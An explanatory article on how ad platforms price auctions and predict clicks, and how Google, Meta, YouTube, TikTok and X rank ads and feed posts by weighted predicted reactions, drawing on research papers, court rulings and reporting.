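A platform could gain by using less information than it has, even if it rules out biased predictions. In *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions*, Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues (2021) studied a platform that knows every ad's click rate and every advertiser's value per click. The platform may rank ads by less precise estimates of their click rates, as long as each ad's estimates are calibrated.

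The simplest example has two ads whose advertisers both value a click at $1. Each ad's click rate is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, independently of the other's. Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple. The better ad is worth 87.5 cents per impression on average, so that is the most the platform could earn.

If the platform ranks the ads by their true click rates, the winner pays the weaker ad's value per impression. That is 50 cents in three cases out of four and $1 in the fourth, or 62.5 cents on average. If the platform always predicts 75% for both ads, they tie, the winner pays the full $1 a click, and average revenue rises to 75 cents per impression. But when the true rates differ, the weaker ad now wins half the time, which wastes an average of 12.5 cents of value per impression across all auctions.

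Bergemann and colleagues found a way to avoid the waste. The platform uses only two predictions, 74% and 76%. Over 100 auctions it assigns them as follows.

| True click rates | Auctions | Predictions | Price per click | Revenue per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 50%, one 100% | 50 | 74% for the weaker, 76% for the stronger | $0.97 | $0.97 |
| both 50% | 24 | 76% for both | $1.00 | $0.50 |
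| both 50% | 1 | 74% for both | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| both 100% | 24 | 74% for both | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| both 100% | 1 | 76% for both | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The better ad always wins, and the platform earns 86.2 cents per impression. If the two predictions move closer to 75%, revenue approaches 87.5 cents and the advertisers' profit approaches zero.

Oddly, two poor ads usually get the higher prediction and two good ones the lower. This makes the predictions calibrated. Each ad gets a prediction of 74% in 50 of the 100 auctions. Its true rate is 50% in 26 of those and 100% in 24, which averages 74%. An auditor who checked each ad's calibration would find nothing wrong. The vagueness would show up in log loss, at about 0.56 per impression compared with 0.35 for the true rates.

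Bergemann and colleagues proved that with two advertisers, the platform can't earn more than it would by revealing nothing unless it coordinates the two predictions, so that one ad's prediction reveals something extra about the other's click rate. With three advertisers, partly vague predictions can raise revenue even without coordination. In their example, each ad has a one-in-three chance of being an ad that everyone clicks, and otherwise nobody clicks it. Ranking by true rates earns 26 cents, using the average rate for every ad earns 33 cents, and a partly vague prediction earns 37.5 cents.

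Their main theorem extends the two-ad result to any number of advertisers whose ads have the same prospects before the click rates are known. The platform can then collect almost the entire value. When one ad is stronger on average, the best predictions are still partly vague, more so about the winner than about the loser.

A platform paid per click still earns more if it knows the true click rates, even when ranking ads by those rates would not maximise its revenue. It needs them to decide when to predict 74% and when 76%. In the two-ad example, a platform that didn't know them would earn 75 cents instead of 86.

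*Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) drops the demanding assumption that the platform knows every advertiser's value, and assumes it knows only how likely each value is. With one slot and second-price payment, advertisers still bid honestly whatever the predictions are, because they pay only for actual clicks. Vague predictions therefore affect only who wins and at what price. The 74% and 76% scheme no longer works as designed, since the platform can't tell in advance which ad a given pair of predictions will select. The paper gives a method that can get as close as desired to the highest possible revenue, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of advertisers. For two advertisers with the same prospects, it also gives a simpler scheme that does well if no range of click values is much more common than another.

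### Google's price adjustments

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes his finding that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices" for text ads, meaning prices above the level competition would allow.

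The opinion described several ways in which Google had tuned its auctions to raise prices. In one, a form of squashing, Google raised the score of a runner-up whose predicted click rate was well below the leader's, so the leader had to pay more. In another, Google randomly swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave advertisers a reason to bid higher to avoid the swap. Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, testified that such changes could raise prices by 5%, and by 10% for some searches.

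Google said that the changes brought prices closer to what the ads were worth, and that its ads had improved as their prices rose. Mehta did not accept that better quality accounted for the increases. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against Google* quotes him as writing that the only apparent limits on Google's pricing were a possible outcry from advertisers and bad publicity. He also found that advertisers now got less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of Google's keyword matching. This made it harder for them to respond to higher prices by dropping poor searches.

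The ruling is good evidence that a dominant platform can change its auction to raise prices and still keep its advertisers. But Mehta attributed Google's power over prices to the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and a search engine with strong rivals might lose advertisers if it did the same. He was also judging competition, and did not decide whether the changes showed users worse ads.

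The case is still open. Mehta issued his final remedies on 5 December 2025, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*. They require Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions and to share some search data with competitors. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that the data sharing still had not begun because nobody had settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards.

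Both sides have appealed. Google argues that the government is punishing a successful competitor (Perlman, 2026, *Google Urges DC Circ. To Nix DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants the appeals court to reconsider Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

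### Clicks that do not sell

Even if a platform predicts every click correctly, it has not predicted sales, which are what the advertiser wants. Because the advertiser pays for each click, it seems to have a reason to discourage clicks from people who won't buy.

Suppose A's advertiser makes $40 on each sale and 5% of the people who click buy something, so a click is worth $2. Ten thousand impressions bring 300 clicks and 15 sales, and the advertiser pays $400, or $1.33 a click. The advertiser then adds the product's price to the ad. The 15 buyers still click, but 100 people who would have found the price too high no longer do. At the same $1.33 a click, the bill falls to $267.

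Under Google's original ranking, however, the saving disappears once the predictions reflect A's lower click rate of 2%. A's price then rises to 4 cents divided by 2%, or $2 a click, and the bill returns to $400. A must also raise its bid to $3, the new value of a click, to keep its old score. When the predictions are accurate, A in effect pays for the impression, so useless clicks add nothing to its bill. If the platform ranked by bid alone, the price per click would not depend on A's click rate, and the saving would last. Squashing preserves part of the saving. With α = 0.8, the bill falls from $498 to $459.

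A useless click still costs the user some time, and neither the advertiser nor the platform pays for it.

### Clicks the ad did not cause

Some people who click on an ad and buy something would have bought it anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured how often this happened at eBay. In March 2012 the company stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the name "eBay", but kept buying them on Google. Of the paid clicks it gave up, 99.5% arrived through the unpaid links instead. Most people who searched for eBay evidently already meant to go there, and they clicked on whichever link came first.

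Ads for other searches, such as the names of products, seemed more likely to bring new business. To test this, eBay switched off these ads on Google in about 30% of US local markets and compared sales with the rest of the country. Sales fell by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis estimated a return of −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%), or about 37 cents back for each dollar spent. Correlating ad spending with sales would have given a return of well over 1,000%, because eBay spent most when and where people were already shopping.

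eBay's ads attracted new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases the ads did not change. A little-known shop would probably have fewer regular customers, so eBay's result can't be applied to advertisers in general.

A click model cannot distinguish people persuaded by an ad from people who would have bought anyway. It is trained on what people clicked after seeing an ad, and regular customers searching for eBay are among the most likely to click. A more accurate model identifies these customers more reliably. If the advertiser credits the ad with their purchases, it bids too much and the platform profits. An advertiser that runs experiments like eBay's can lower its bids, though few have enough sales to detect such small effects.

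### Charging for the user's time

An ad that leads to a slow or misleading site wastes the user's time, but the ad's score depends only on its bid and click rate. A scammer may outbid honest shops because each victim is worth so much to the scammer.

Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad Auction Design and User Experience*, proposed adding the missing cost to the auction. People who have clicked on a bad ad are less likely to click on ads later, which costs the search engine future revenue. The platform would estimate this hidden cost for each ad and subtract it from the bid:

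score = (bid − hidden cost per click) × predicted CTR

Suppose each click on A costs the search engine 30 cents in later revenue and clicks on B cost nothing. A's score falls from 6 cents to 5.1, which still beats B's 4. A's price rises from $1.33 to $1.63 a click, so its advertiser pays for the lost revenue and can avoid the extra 30 cents by improving its site. If each click on A cost the search engine $1 in later revenue, A would score only 3 cents and B would win.

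The charge covers the search engine's loss, which may be much smaller than the user's. A user who wastes ten minutes on a bad site but clicks just as readily the next day adds nothing to the hidden cost. To set the right charge, the search engine must also measure how today's ads affect later clicks, which a model trained to predict the next click does not do.

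## Engineering reports: how advertising companies predict clicks

In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) described the model that predicted clicks on Google's search ads. When they presented it at a conference, they said that search ads "align incentives". The search engine earns money only if the user clicks, so it has an incentive to show only relevant ads, which are the only ads the user wants to see.

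Xinran He, Junfeng Pan and colleagues (2014) also linked payment to prediction in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*. Advertisers pay only for measurable responses, such as clicks, so click prediction is central to most online advertising systems.

Both statements are good evidence of why the companies invested in prediction, but "align incentives" is a stronger claim. Under pay-per-click, the search engine and the user both lose when an ad is so irrelevant that nobody clicks it, but their interests can otherwise differ. An ad with a $10 bid and a 1% click rate scores 10 cents and beats an ad with a $2 bid and a 4% click rate, which scores 8 cents, although users click the second four times as often. Users may also click an ad and regret it.

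### One prediction, step by step

Google's 2013 model was a logistic regression. It represented each search and ad as a list of *features*, such as the words in the search or in the ad's text, and kept a weight for each feature. Suppose someone searches for "walking boots" and ad A is a candidate. The weights in this example are invented, and a real impression would have hundreds of features.

| Feature | Weight |
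|---|---|
| constant, present every time | −4.00 |
| "boots" appears in both the search and the ad | +0.82 |
| "handmade" appears in the ad | −0.30 |
| Sum | −3.48 |

The model converts the sum s into a probability with the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

which gives 3%. The auction multiplies this by A's bid of $2. The score of 6 cents beats B's 4, so the user sees A, and a click would cost the advertiser $1.33.

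The platform then records the outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and corrects each weight w:

w ← w − η(p − y)x

Here x is the feature's value (1 if present, 0 if not) and η is the step size, say 0.1. After a click, p − y is −0.97, so all three weights rise by 0.097 and the next prediction for the same search and ad is 4%. Without a click, each weight falls by 0.003 and the prediction stays just under 3%.

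If the model predicts a 3% click rate and the true rate is also 3%, a hundred impressions bring about three large upward corrections and 97 small downward ones, which cancel. If the true rate is 5%, the upward corrections outweigh the downward ones until the prediction reaches about 5%. This is how training with log loss leads in practice to probabilities that match actual click rates. Each correction also affects the predictions for other ads that share a feature, so a click on an ad for handmade boots slightly raises the prediction for handmade soap.

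McMahan and colleagues had to maintain billions of weights and make billions of predictions each day. In some of their models, half the features appeared only once in billions of examples. To save computing time, they trained on every search in which someone clicked an ad but only a fraction of the others. If they kept one in ten of the searches without a click, they counted each one ten times, because the model would otherwise have predicted far too many clicks.

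### The gains of 2013 and 2014

The step size mattered a great deal. McMahan and colleagues compared a million training examples from English searches in the United States with a hundred from Icelandic searches in Iceland. The American weights need only fine adjustment, so small steps suit them and large steps would make them swing wildly. But with small steps, the Icelandic weights would never reach sensible values.

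Google therefore gave each feature its own step size, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples containing that feature. The Icelandic steps would then be about a hundred times as large as the American ones. This change cut the model's ranking loss, which is the chance that it scores a random unclicked impression above a random clicked one, by 11.2%. The engineers considered a 1% reduction large. Google published only the relative change, but a loss of 20%, for example, would have fallen to 17.8%.

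Ranking loss ignores the size of the predictions, which auctions need for prices. Facebook's engineers preferred a measure called *normalised entropy*:

NE = model's average log loss ÷ log loss from always predicting the average click rate

A model that does no better than always predicting the average click rate has a normalised entropy of 1. With an average click rate of 3%, the denominator is 0.135, so a model with an average log loss of 0.108 has a normalised entropy of 0.80. Without the division, a model could look worse just because its ads had a higher click rate, since the denominator would be 0.693 at a click rate of 50%.

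They also tracked calibration as the ratio of predicted clicks to actual clicks. A ratio of 1 shows only that the total is right.

Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its features, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of them. Facebook's engineers addressed this by first passing impressions through decision trees. Each tree sorts impressions into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user clicked an ad last week and whether this ad is for a game. Each group then becomes a feature with its own weight in the regression. Using the trees and the regression together cut normalised entropy by about 3.4%, which would lower a value of 0.80 to 0.77.

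Features describing the past behaviour of the user or the ad were much more useful than those describing the current context. Training the model daily instead of weekly improved its predictions by about another 1%. A company that wants to predict clicks therefore has a reason to record what its users do and to keep those records up to date.

Companies choose which results to publish, and they have more reason to publish successes. McMahan and colleagues did list some techniques that failed, including dropout, which randomly deletes features during training and had worked well in image recognition. On Google's ads it never helped and usually made predictions worse. They did not report how much money the 11.2% improvement was worth, or whether users found the ads more useful.

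### Precision for pricing

By 2022 Google had replaced logistic regression with a neural network for search ads. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network has billions of weights, that it was trained on over 100 billion examples, and that many dozens of engineers may work on one such model.

Their example is a search for "yarn for sale", with one yarn shop at a predicted click rate of 15.3% and another at 10.4%. Both ads are relevant, and if only relevance mattered, a search engine could show them in either order. The auction needs the exact rates because they affect the price. If the two shops bid the same amount, the first pays 68% of its bid for each click. If the model had predicted 14% for the first shop, that shop would pay 74%.

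The model must also predict things that rarely happen. An ad that usually appears low on the page may set the price for the one at the top, so Google needs to estimate how often people would click the lower ad if it were at the top. Ads low on the page get few clicks however good they are, so a model that ignores position would underrate them. Google splits the prediction between a large network that assesses the ad and a small one that assesses its position and appearance. The model must also predict few clicks for irrelevant ads, although Google tries never to show such ads and so has little data on them.

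Anil and colleagues found that when the same model was trained twice on the same data, the two sets of predictions could differ by as much as 20% on average, although both were equally accurate overall. If one version predicted a click rate of 2.7% for ad A and the other predicted 3.3%, the advertiser would pay $1.48 a click under the first and $1.21 under the second. Using a smoother mathematical function inside the network reduced the difference to less than 10%.

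Progress had slowed by then, and Google counted an accuracy gain of more than 0.1% as significant. Doubling the size of the network gained 0.13% but required 36% more computation for training. The largest gain in the paper, 0.81%, came from adding a penalty for scoring an unclicked ad above a clicked one in the same search. Lyu and colleagues' pairwise penalty is similar but also accounts for bids. Google's penalty distorts the predicted probabilities, so Google kept log loss alongside it and added constraints to the training objective to keep the predictions calibrated.

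Anil and colleagues say that small improvements in the model often lead to a better user experience, and that companies often treat clicks as the main sign that an ad is useful to users. If clicks are the measure of user experience, a model that finds more of them improves it almost by definition. Another measure, such as a survey or how often people return to a site, would be needed to find out whether users think their experience has improved.

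### Better on old data, no better live

Most accuracy figures come from records of past impressions. *AIE* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese technology company Huawei, reports that click models commonly do well on such records but bring no significant improvement when they run live.

They blame this partly on the auction, because a platform records clicks only on ads that won. In their example, users would click an ad 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the context, and the best rival ad is worth 60 cents per impression. If the advertiser bids $1, the ad wins only in the first context, so its recorded click rate is 90%. If the advertiser bids $10, the ad wins in all three contexts, and if they are equally common, its recorded rate falls to 50% even though only the bid has changed.

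Huawei's remedy gives extra weight in training to clicks on ads with high bids. A second change makes the model predict market prices as a side task. In a month-long live test, the two changes together raised eCPM by 5.76% and the click-through rate by 2.44%, so the value of each click must have risen by about 3%. Yang and colleagues note that the method raises the predictions for high bidders, which helps the platform win valuable impressions from competing ad buyers. Some of the extra revenue may come from favouring high bids rather than from predicting clicks more accurately.

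### From clicks to purchases

Advertisers mostly care about *conversions*, which are purchases or other actions they want, such as installing an app. A platform that predicts conversions can rank ads by

bid per sale × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a sale

This helps when users differ in ways the advertiser cannot see. A's advertiser makes $40 on a sale and bids $2 a click, because 5% of the people who click buy something. Suppose this average covers two equally large groups, one in which 9% of clicks lead to a sale and one in which 1% do. If the advertiser bids per click, A scores 6 cents in both groups and beats B, which scores 4. If the advertiser instead bids $40 per sale, A scores 10.8 cents in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so B takes the slot in the second group. The average value of an impression rises from 6 cents to 7.4.

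Sales are hard to predict because they are rare. Ten thousand impressions of A produce about 300 clicks but only 15 sales. By chance alone, the number of clicks typically varies by about 6% and the number of sales by about 26%. A model that learned only from one ad's sales would take a very long time to become accurate, so it helps to pool data from many ads and kinds of behaviour.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done this on a very large scale with its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM (Meta, 2025). GEM borrows methods from the large language models behind chatbots and learns from users' past activity, including what they did with ordinary posts as well as ads. Meta then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of Facebook and Instagram, partly by training them to imitate GEM's predictions.

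According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters (adjustable numbers like the weights above) and trains on several thousand processors. In twelve months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train it. The model predicts click rates and conversion rates, and Meta still measures its quality by normalised entropy.

Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that multiplying computing power by a given factor improves normalised entropy by a roughly constant amount, with no sign so far of levelling off. Histories that mix views, clicks and purchases give better predictions than histories of one kind of action. Past behaviour is therefore still among the most valuable data, as it was at Facebook in 2014, though a user's history may now contain thousands of events.

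Google also continues to build large ad models. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) is about the systems Google uses to train models that recommend ads and score them in auctions.

The next table lists gains that Meta has claimed. The first row comes from AdExchanger's *Meta's Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss* and the last from TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, which both report on the company's quarterly results. The March figures are from Meta (2026), an engineering post about a model that uses more computation for some ad requests than for others.

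| Announced | Change | Ad clicks | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Lattice, which merges smaller ad models, extended to app ads | not given | nearly +3% |
| November 2025 | GEM, results for the second quarter of 2025 | not given | +5% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook Feed |
| March 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram | +5% (click-through rate) | +3% |
| August 2026 | models of user histories and other changes, cumulative | +3.5% on Facebook | +6% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook |
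| October 2026 | ad models and "AI-driven user understanding" | +8.3% on Facebook | +15.7% |

Gains of a few per cent are plausible for a company with this much data, but outsiders cannot check them. In its engineering posts, Meta doesn't explain how it measured the gains or give margins of error. The March figures apply to "targeted users", a group that Meta does not define. Readers cannot add up the rows, because the cumulative figures for August may include earlier gains and the October figures may have a different starting point.

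Revenue is easier to verify, but it has many causes. AdExchanger reported that Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when it showed 14% more ads and charged 10% more for each. Meta attributed the higher prices to demand from advertisers. Better predictions may have contributed to that demand, but a strong economy may have as well.

More conversions do not necessarily mean that the ads caused more sales. A model trained on purchases is even better than a click model at finding people who would have bought anyway, like eBay's regular customers. Meta would need experiments like eBay's to measure how many extra sales the ads caused.

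A purchase is stronger evidence than a click that a user wanted what the ad offered, because the user paid for it. But Meta can't tell from the purchase whether the user was glad of it a month later.

In 2025 Meta said it was working towards a single engagement model that would rank both ads and ordinary posts. In its August 2026 posts, Meta still describes GEM as a model for ads.

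## Published ranking formulas: how predicted reactions came to order feeds

One model could rank both ads and posts, as Meta plans, because the two kinds of score have much the same form. In a pay-per-click auction, an ad's score is

bid × P(click)

and in a feed, a post's score is typically

w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Here P is the predicted probability that this user will react in a given way, and each w is a *weight*, the number of points the platform gives that reaction. Unlike an ad's score, which is an amount of money per impression, a post's score is in points that mean nothing outside the formula. Doubling every weight would leave the feed in the same order.

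Changing a single weight can reverse the order of posts in a feed. Suppose a feed has three posts to rank for one user. The predictions below are invented, but the weights are real. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives Twitter's 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. In August 2026 X, as Twitter is now called, published a reply weight of 5. The last two columns show each post's score, multiplied by 100.

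| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 24% | 1% | 0.4% | 18.4 | 15 |
| News of a cancelled bus route | 14% | 2% | 1% | 22.5 | 14 |
| A jeer at the user's football team | 4% | 1% | 2% | 30 | 13 |

Lowering the reply weight from the higher value to the lower moves the jeer from first place to last and the wedding photo from last to first, although the user and the predictions are the same. The whole reversal happens as the weight falls from about 6.7 to 6.

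Li and Gao describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgement made by the platform. In practice, a bad forecast can have the same effect as changing the weights. If the model predicts twice as many replies as people write, the feed looks as it would with accurate predictions and double the reply weight. A feed therefore needs some calibration too, at least between different kinds of reaction.

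### Nobody pays for a wasted reaction

Unlike an advertiser, who chooses a bid and pays for each click, a platform chooses how much weight its feed gives each predicted reaction, and nobody pays if the reaction turns out to be worthless.

An advertiser whose ad attracts useless clicks has reason to lower its bid, which brings the ad's score back down. A feed has no such correction. If the writer of the bus post adds "What do you think?" and the chance of a reply doubles to 2%, a reply weight of 5 raises the score from 14 to 19 and the post moves to the top of the feed. Because the weight is fixed, the extra replies raise the score by this much even if they are worth nothing to anyone.

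A platform that wants to discourage this has to write rules against it. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of X's code from early December 2026, Mick reports that X labels posts that seem to fish for replies and that, according to notes in the code, predicted replies to those posts don't count. He could not confirm that the rule was live because one switch is missing from the public code.

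### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's engineers had found a similar problem with clicks. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin noted that ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. They instead ranked videos by expected watch time per impression, which they predicted by changing how they trained a click model.

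The last step of their neural network was a logistic regression, like the one in Google's 2013 ad model. In training, an impression without a click counted once, and an impression with a click counted in proportion to the time watched. Suppose 100 impressions of a video bring 5 clicks, and each viewer watches for four minutes. If a minute counts as one, the clicked impressions count for 20 and the others for 95. The model then learns odds of 20 to 95, or 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per impression. The approximation is good as long as clicks are rare. The score is in effect

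P(click) × expected minutes watched after a click

so watch time has taken the place of the bid.

Three years later Zhe Zhao, Lichan Hong and colleagues described a more elaborate system in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). It predicted clicks and watch time, which they called engagement, and also likes and other ratings, which they called satisfaction. The system multiplied the predictions instead of adding them, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. Multiplying means that one prediction near zero pulls down the whole score, whereas in a sum a high chance of another reaction can make up for it.

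TikTok's formula came out through a leak. Ben Smith of the New York Times, in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (December 2021), reported on an internal document that the company confirmed was authentic. It gave a simplified version of the score:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and the V terms are weights whose values the published formula does not give. According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily users, so it optimised for whether people came back and how long they stayed.

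These three disclosures are good evidence of how the companies ranked videos at the time, but they are not reliable evidence of how the companies rank them now. YouTube changed its design between the two papers, and the TikTok document is at least five years old.

### Twitter and X

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023, with the weights in an accompanying file. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* calls this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. A reply counted as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. (One early commentary, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, put it at 27 retweets, which is twice what those weights imply.)

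X released new code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised it, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A version of Grok, the company's language model, now made the predictions. X's notes on the code still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the release did little to help researchers understand how X worked.

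A larger release in August 2026 included the weights. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Copying a post's link is worth about 40 times as much as a like. Some weights are negative, such as −43 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that our user will mark the jeer "not interested", the jeer's score drops from 13 to 8.7.

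JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular user will react, not the number of reports or likes a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, even though its weight of 234 is 468 times the 0.5 given to a like. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. If the chance of a like is 4% and the chance of a report is one in 100,000, the like adds 2 points to the score, on the scale of the table, and the report takes away about 0.2.

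A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to how much a company values a reaction. Twitter explained in its 2023 notes that it first set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally on average, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

#### Angry replies

X also changed one weight in practice. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier. He said the predictor was the largest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his post.

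In the code that JOPR examined, the boost is added rather than multiplied. When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. If the friend in the example also follows our user, the wedding photo's score rises from 15 to 21, well ahead of the jeer. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise, but outsiders can check neither claim.

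Li and Gao would also change the form of the formula. They class likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They object that a sum lets many quick reactions make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets that linked to low-credibility sources, compared with 46% for tweets with the same total engagement that linked to high-credibility sources. They tested different rules in a simulation of Twitter's 2023 system. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to others, and sometimes increased it. A threshold that held a tweet back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce this relative exposure.

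Bier's account raises a problem for this proposal, because a furious reply takes as much typing as a thoughtful one. In the example, requiring at least a 1% chance of a reply would filter out the wedding photo but not the jeer. The simulation also assumes that people would keep writing the same kinds of post, even though the proposal would give them a new reason to provoke replies.

#### How far the public code can be trusted

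X's is the only formula described so far with recent weights, and those go out of date within months. By Mick's reading, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The formula has remained a weighted sum since 2023.

JOPR also found five adjustments after the sum, including a 25% cut for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and a growing penalty for several posts by the same author.

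Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline. They found 13 places where the working code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. They also warn that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations. X said that publishing them would help spammers.

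### From ad models to feed models at Facebook

There is evidence that feed scoring at Facebook came directly from ad scoring. Without such evidence, the similarity between ad scores and feed scores could be a coincidence, since anyone ranking things by uncertain reactions may arrive at a weighted probability.

In *How Facebook Got Addicted to Spreading Misinformation* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Karen Hao traced how Facebook came to order its feed by predicted reactions. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had worked on predicting ad clicks for Microsoft's search engine Bing, joined Facebook in 2012 and first worked on its ads. Hao explains that a model that could predict who would click an ad could also predict who would like or share a post. Candela later led an applied machine-learning group that built FBLearner Flow, a system that let engineers across the company train their own models.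 Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested new models on a small group of users and discarded those that reduced engagement too much.

Company sources support much of this. Quiñonero Candela co-wrote Facebook's 2014 paper on predicting ad clicks. The engineering post *Introducing FBLearner Flow* (2016) reported that more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used the system, and listed ranking news feed stories among the company's uses of machine learning. A later post, *How Machine Learning Powers Facebook's News Feed Ranking Algorithm* (2021), gives the weighted sum of predictions explicitly.

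Facebook was already ranking posts by weighted reactions before Quiñonero Candela arrived. In 2010 its engineers presented a formula called EdgeRank. For each reaction to a post, it multiplied the user's closeness to the person who had reacted, a weight for the type of reaction, and a factor that shrank with time, then added up the results. EdgeRank mostly used what other people had already done, whereas the later models predicted what the user would do next.

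Hao's account is strong evidence that people and methods moved from ads to the feed, but much weaker evidence that Facebook got the idea of rewarding reactions from advertising. Facebook also kept changing its ranking weights for its own reasons, most famously in 2018.

The two kinds of system are still converging. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying on an earnings call that the company was working on merging large language models with the recommendation systems behind its feeds and ads.

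### Does advertising cause the engagement objective?

Shared methods don't tell us why a company wants engagement. To see what advertising contributes, it helps to split a platform's revenue into three parts:

revenue = visits × ads per visit × revenue per ad

Whether advertisers pay by the impression, click or sale directly affects only how much a platform earns from each ad it shows. The order of posts mainly affects how many ads people see, because a more engaging feed may bring them back more often or keep them scrolling for longer. A platform gains from this under any of the three pricing models. Pay-per-click gives it a special reason to predict clicks on ads, but not to predict replies to a friend's photo.

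The three parts can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented and describe one user in one month.

| Change | Visits | Ads per visit | Revenue per ad | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 1.0 cents | $6.00 |
| New ranking, with longer but fewer visits | 54 | 12 | 1.0 cents | $6.48 |
| The same ranking, but ads sell for less | 54 | 12 | 0.9 cents | $5.83 |
| Old ranking, with more ads between posts | 57 | 12 | 1.0 cents | $6.84 |

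With the new ranking, the user scrolls past 8% more posts in a month. Whether the platform profits depends on how much it earns from the extra ads. Advertisers with fixed budgets may pay less for each ad, or the user may be too tired by then to buy anything. In this example, the platform would earn most by keeping the old ranking and adding more ads, even though the user would visit a little less. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) build an economic model of this choice between using people's attention for ads and using it for content.

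Advertising therefore gives a platform a reason to care about return visits and time spent, which TikTok named as its aims in its document. Likes and replies matter to revenue only if they lead to more visits, longer visits or better-targeted ads. A reply might bring back both the person who wrote it and the original poster, who gets a notification.

It is harder to show that revenue motivated a particular change. In October 2026 Musk announced that X would get better at predicting how long people look at posts, and claimed that time spent on X was rising fast. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that more time can mean more ads, but that the announcement does not establish advertising revenue as the reason.

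X's code contains one clear case of advertising changing the order of posts, for reasons unrelated to engagement. JOPR found that after ranking, X may rearrange ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside content that is safe for the advertiser's brand.

### Subscription services rank by predicted viewing too

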